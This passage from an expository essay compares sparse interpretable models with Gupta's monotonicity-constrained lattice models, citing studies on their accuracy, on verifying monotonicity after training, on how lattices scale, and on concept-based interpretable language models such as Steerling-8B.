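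Rudin and Gupta differ partly because they have different decisions in mind. A judge who wants to add the seriousness of a crime to a risk score has to know how much the other factors count, and a guarantee about the direction of a factor's effect doesn't provide that. In Gupta's coffee-shop example, nobody will inspect the model before each recommendation, so it matters more that the model behaves sensibly without oversight.

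A sparse model can still get things wrong, as the CORELS rules show. For a woman with two prior offenses, the model predicts no arrest at age 20, because none of the rules applies to her. It predicts an arrest at 22, because the second rule applies, and no arrest again at 25. Rudin writes that a recidivism model's predicted risk should decrease with age and then level off. A monotonicity constraint on age would have prevented the increase between 20 and 22. But anyone who reads the three rules carefully can find this increase, even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

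In the asthma case, a constraint would have helped only if someone had known to ask for it. Engineers could have required that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk, but the low risk rating surprised the people working on the project. A model small enough to read would have given doctors a chance to notice the problem without suspecting it first.

Gupta's guarantees also show a limit to Rudin's fidelity argument, which is about a second model $g$ that gives an answer for every input. The statement "a higher GPA never lowers the output" instead places $f$ in the set $M$ of all functions with that property. $f \in M$ can be exactly true even though $M$ contains infinitely many other functions, so a description can leave out almost everything about a model without being wrong about any input.

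One of Rudin's own examples works in a similar way. A lender's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, any one of which is enough. However long the list is, a rejected applicant needs to hear only one ground that applies, such as having at least four bad past trades.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation could point out that a proof, after training, that a neural network never penalized a higher grade would be just as reliable as Gupta's guarantee. But the network might not have the property, and proving it for a large network is difficult. Gupta's lattices avoid both problems.

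## Whether built-in constraints keep accuracy, give understanding and scale up

A constraint removes some of the functions a model could have learned, and one of those might have predicted better. Rudin expects little loss of accuracy when many models fit the data about equally well. Gupta and her colleagues tried to measure the loss, mostly on Google's data.

### Accuracy in Google's 2016 studies

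In one of the 2016 studies, Gupta and colleagues trained models to decide whether two listings describe the same business. Engineers required that the score never fall as any of seven similarities rose, such as that of the names or streets. The features interact strongly, and a linear model handles such cases badly. For example, a closed pizza place and its replacement share an address, so the model has to use the difference in their names, but two Starbucks cafes across the street from each other share a name. The table shows test accuracy for this task and two others.

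| Task | Training examples | Linear model | Random forest | Constrained lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match business listings | 8,000 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Match ads to searches | 235,996 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Decide whether to show a web page element | 20,000 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

Without its constraints, the business-matching lattice scored 81.4%, half a point lower. That is only about 20 of the 4,000 test pairs, but the difference was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues think the constraints reduced overfitting, since the training set was small and contained mostly hard cases. Even the near tie on ads is a good result for their approach, because a random forest doesn't guarantee that its predictions will obey the constraints.

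In the YouTube study, which had 400 million training examples, the constraints lowered accuracy on recorded clicks by about half a percentage point. Yet the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement when the team tested them on the live site. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how they collected the clicks. In a typical example, a user had clicked a suggested video in second place or lower, and the model had to learn that the user preferred it to the video just above. Both videos had already ranked high enough to be seen. A live system has to rank all the candidates, including many with combinations of features that rarely appear in the click data. Fitting the common combinations more closely seems to have made the unconstrained model behave oddly on the rare ones. The test pairs came from the same clicks, so this odd behavior hardly lowered its test accuracy.

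This is the best evidence for Gupta's claim that test accuracy can understate the value of a constraint. But the paper gives no figures for the live improvement, and sampling is not the only possible explanation. The rule favoring fresh videos may also have helped by capturing a preference that users' clicks didn't show.

The 2018 experiments with diminishing-returns constraints were less encouraging. Gupta and colleagues submitted the results to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where a reviewer noted that every other model did "much worse" than an ordinary neural network on the jigsaw puzzle sales. The reviewer warned, however, that the test data differed from the training data. The reviewer also noted that the extra constraints made no difference to the lattices on wine ratings, with 61 features, and slightly increased the error on a ranking task with 15 features. The reviewer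 thought the paper still lacked a "killer application" in which shape constraints clearly improved performance.

### Later tests and mistaken rules

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted whether men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. They asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival and ended up with nine rules. One was that a more advanced tumor never raises the predicted chance of survival. They then trained gradient boosted trees with and without the rules on about 68,000 patients. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning a 77% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who had died. The unconstrained model broke the clinicians' expectations even where patients were not scarce.

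Vallon and colleagues also repeated the comparison on smaller samples. The constrained model predicted better than the unconstrained one with 100 or 200 patients, and from 300 upward the two were about equal. When they reversed all nine rules, accuracy fell at every sample size, so whether constraints preserve accuracy depends on which rules they impose.

Lending data show a small cost more often. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. He defined the price as the relative loss in AUC:

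$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%.$$

The largest loss he found for sensible constraints, 2.9%, would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. On the two largest datasets, the loss was at most about 0.2%. One of these covered peer-to-peer loans, with training data from 2007 to 2015 and test data from 2017 and 2018. If constraints generally helped when conditions change, one might expect a gain on this dataset, but any gain was negligible.

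Constraints reduced accuracy in one case, a set of Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 financial ratios with only 7,352 training examples. The predicted probabilities worsened more than the ranking did, and their average squared error (the Brier score) rose by about 13%. A German dataset with only 700 training examples and four constraints showed no clear loss, so a small dataset alone doesn't explain the result. Koklev suspects that the number of constraints relative to the amount of data matters.

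Some of the 41 rules may also have been wrong. When Koklev reversed the rules, the average loss in performance was 8.6%, and on one dataset the loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. For the Polish companies, reversing them made the loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev attributes this small difference to the structure of the dataset, but he also advises modelers to reconsider their rules when the loss is close to what the reversed rules produce.

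The experts who supply constraints can be mistaken. Poursanidis, Link and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models*, asked a specialist in metal milling how friction should affect surface roughness and cutting force. The model they trained with those rules behaved strangely, and they found that the rules conflicted with the data, apparently because a single friction number doesn't capture how a tool's coating behaves. They dropped the rules. In their other two applications, models chosen automatically by software had somewhat lower test error than the constrained models but broke most of the experts' rules. The difference in error can't be attributed to the constraints alone, because the constrained models were polynomials and the software could choose among many types of model.

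Gupta and colleagues warned in 2016 against using the data to choose the constraints, for example by fitting a linear model and constraining each feature in the direction of its slope, because the slopes can be misleading when features are correlated. Koklev recommends leaving a feature such as age unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a constraint, since its effect on credit risk may reverse.

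A softer method tolerates some error in the rules. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) penalizes a neural network when its average response to a feature strays from an expected curve. In one test, the network predicted the strength of concrete after training only on samples up to 15 days old. Adding a penalty based on the rule that strength grows with the logarithm of age greatly reduced its errors on older concrete when the penalty covered the whole range of ages. Applying the penalty only at ages in the training data helped little or made predictions worse. This supports Gupta's view that a rule is most useful where there are no examples. However, the method controls an average, so the predicted strength of a particular mix could still fall with age.

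### Whether control amounts to understanding

The NeurIPS reviewer objected to the 2018 paper on a more basic point, writing that constraints help people control a model but that this is "different" from interpretability. Users who require a curve to rise already know that it rises, the reviewer argued, and if the model has many interacting features, they still can't see its shape, so they learn nothing new. The reviewer asked Gupta and colleagues to qualify the claim of interpretability, test it on users or drop it.

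One reply is that the person who sets a rule is rarely the only one who needs to understand the model. A rejected applicant or a regulator, who didn't choose the constraint, learns something from it. Monotonicity also lets people reason from cases they have seen to cases they haven't. Suppose a constrained admissions model gives 0.60 to an applicant with a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 30, and 0.70 to one with 3.4 and 36. For anyone whose GPA and LSAT score both lie between theirs, the model's output must then be between 0.60 and 0.70, which an unconstrained network would not guarantee.

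That gives the applicant a real but partial understanding, since they still don't know how much a retake might help. The reviewer was right that the 2018 paper needed evidence from users.

Vallon and colleagues provide a little evidence. They had six clinicians compare predictions for 216 patients, 36 each. For every patient, a clinician saw two SHAP charts, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and picked the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. The clinicians picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance, but were more likely to pick it when the charts differed more.

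The charts may be part of the reason. A SHAP chart divides one patient's prediction among his actual characteristics, whereas the constraint governs how the prediction would change if his tumor were more advanced. Nobody told the clinicians about the constraints, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing them helps. Vallon and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues in which medical experts preferred learned rules that were consistent with medical knowledge. That is evidence that constraints make a model more acceptable to experts, but not that they make it easier to understand.

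### Proving monotonicity after training

If the guarantee matters more than the readable table, one could train an ordinary neural network and then try to prove that it is monotonic. This is feasible for networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made of flat pieces. Take an invented one with a single feature, GPA, written $g$:

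$$f(g) = \max(0,\, g-2) - 1.5\,\max(0,\, g-3).$$

The slope is 0 below a GPA of 2, 1 between 2 and 3, and −0.5 above 3. These three slopes are enough to show that the network penalizes increases in GPA above 3. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that handles many features by moving from piece to piece and checking the sign of each slope. If the signs all agree, the network is monotonic over the range checked, because its pieces join without jumps.

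Checking a network for monotonicity is hard because the network can have so many flat pieces. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units, although most never occur. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output too much. The same software can therefore do both. With smooth sigmoid units in place of ReLU, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers. Existing checkers therefore either handle only networks made of flat pieces or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

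A network can also fail the check, and then the designer has to change the network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) proposes training with a penalty on slopes in the wrong direction, running the check, and increasing the penalty until the network passes. The designers still choose the rule in advance and enforce it in training, much as Gupta does, so verification weakens the case for lattices more than the case for constraints.

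### How large a lattice can get

A lattice with two points per feature stores one value for every combination of low and high settings, so with $D$ features it has $2^D$ values. That is 1,024 values for ten features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. The YouTube model had 12 features with three points each, so its lattice had $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ values. Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit for one machine at not much more than 20 features.

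Memory is the main obstacle to scaling up. Standard interpolation combines all $2^D$ corners of a lattice cell for $D$ features, which took about 12 milliseconds with 20 features. A faster method that uses only 21 of the corners took 750 nanoseconds, usually with little difference in accuracy. Training is slower because a fully monotonic lattice with 20 features has to satisfy more than ten million comparisons between neighboring values.

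Gupta's team handled more features by averaging many small lattices, each using only a few features. A single lattice with 50 features would need about a quadrillion values, whereas 50 lattices with eight features each would need $50 \times 2^8 = 12{,}800$ in total. The average keeps the guarantee, because an average of functions that never fall can't fall either.

The model becomes harder to read, though. In this example, each feature appears in eight tables on average, and a table entry is now averaged with others instead of being the model's output. Features that never share a table can't interact. The NeurIPS reviewer doubted that anyone could visualize such an ensemble as a whole. Gupta's guarantees therefore extend to much larger models than the small ones whose parameters are easy to read.

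### Pixels, words and language models

More memory wouldn't help with photographs or text. A monotonicity rule requires a feature that means the same thing in every example, and people must be able to agree on whether increasing it should raise or lower the output. Brightening one pixel might make a picture look more or less like a cat, depending on the pixels around it. Words have no natural order from low to high, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

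Designers can first turn the text into features that have a direction. The business-matching lattice received a score for how similar two names were, rather than the names themselves. Its guarantee covered only how it used that score, so if another program wrongly rated two names as similar, the lattice would reliably count that as evidence of a match.

Some researchers are trying to build meaningful features into language models. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates how strongly human-labeled concepts are present and then predicts from those estimates. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys this design and others. One of them needs no labels and builds the network's internal states from a limited set of learned patterns, which people can often interpret.

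The largest attempt among these sources is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labeled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into labeled concepts $k$, concepts it discovered without labels $u$, and a remainder $r$. Its score for a candidate token $y$ is then an exact sum,

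$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot k + w_y \cdot u + w_y \cdot r,$$

where $w_y$ holds the output weights for that token. A user can see how much each concept contributed and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

On benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected the labeled concepts more accurately, while more training data brought the learned concepts closer to their human labels. A comparison in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes a version of the Steerling design with only about 6 million parameters and 623 concepts.

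A prediction that is an exact sum can still be hard to understand. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, but they include unlabeled concepts, which they train to absorb whatever the labeled ones leave out. A high share therefore doesn't mean that people can name the reasons for a prediction. Labels can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labeled "sports" also carries information about gender.

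They promise "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", meaning questions about what contributed to an output. This is closer to a built-in explanation than to Gupta's guarantees. The last step of Steerling-8B does resemble Gupta's models in one way. Because it is a sum, strengthening one concept while the rest stay fixed always moves a given token's score in the same direction. But training determines that direction, whereas Gupta's engineers choose it beforehand. There is also no constraint on how the network that estimates the concepts from the text responds to a changed word.
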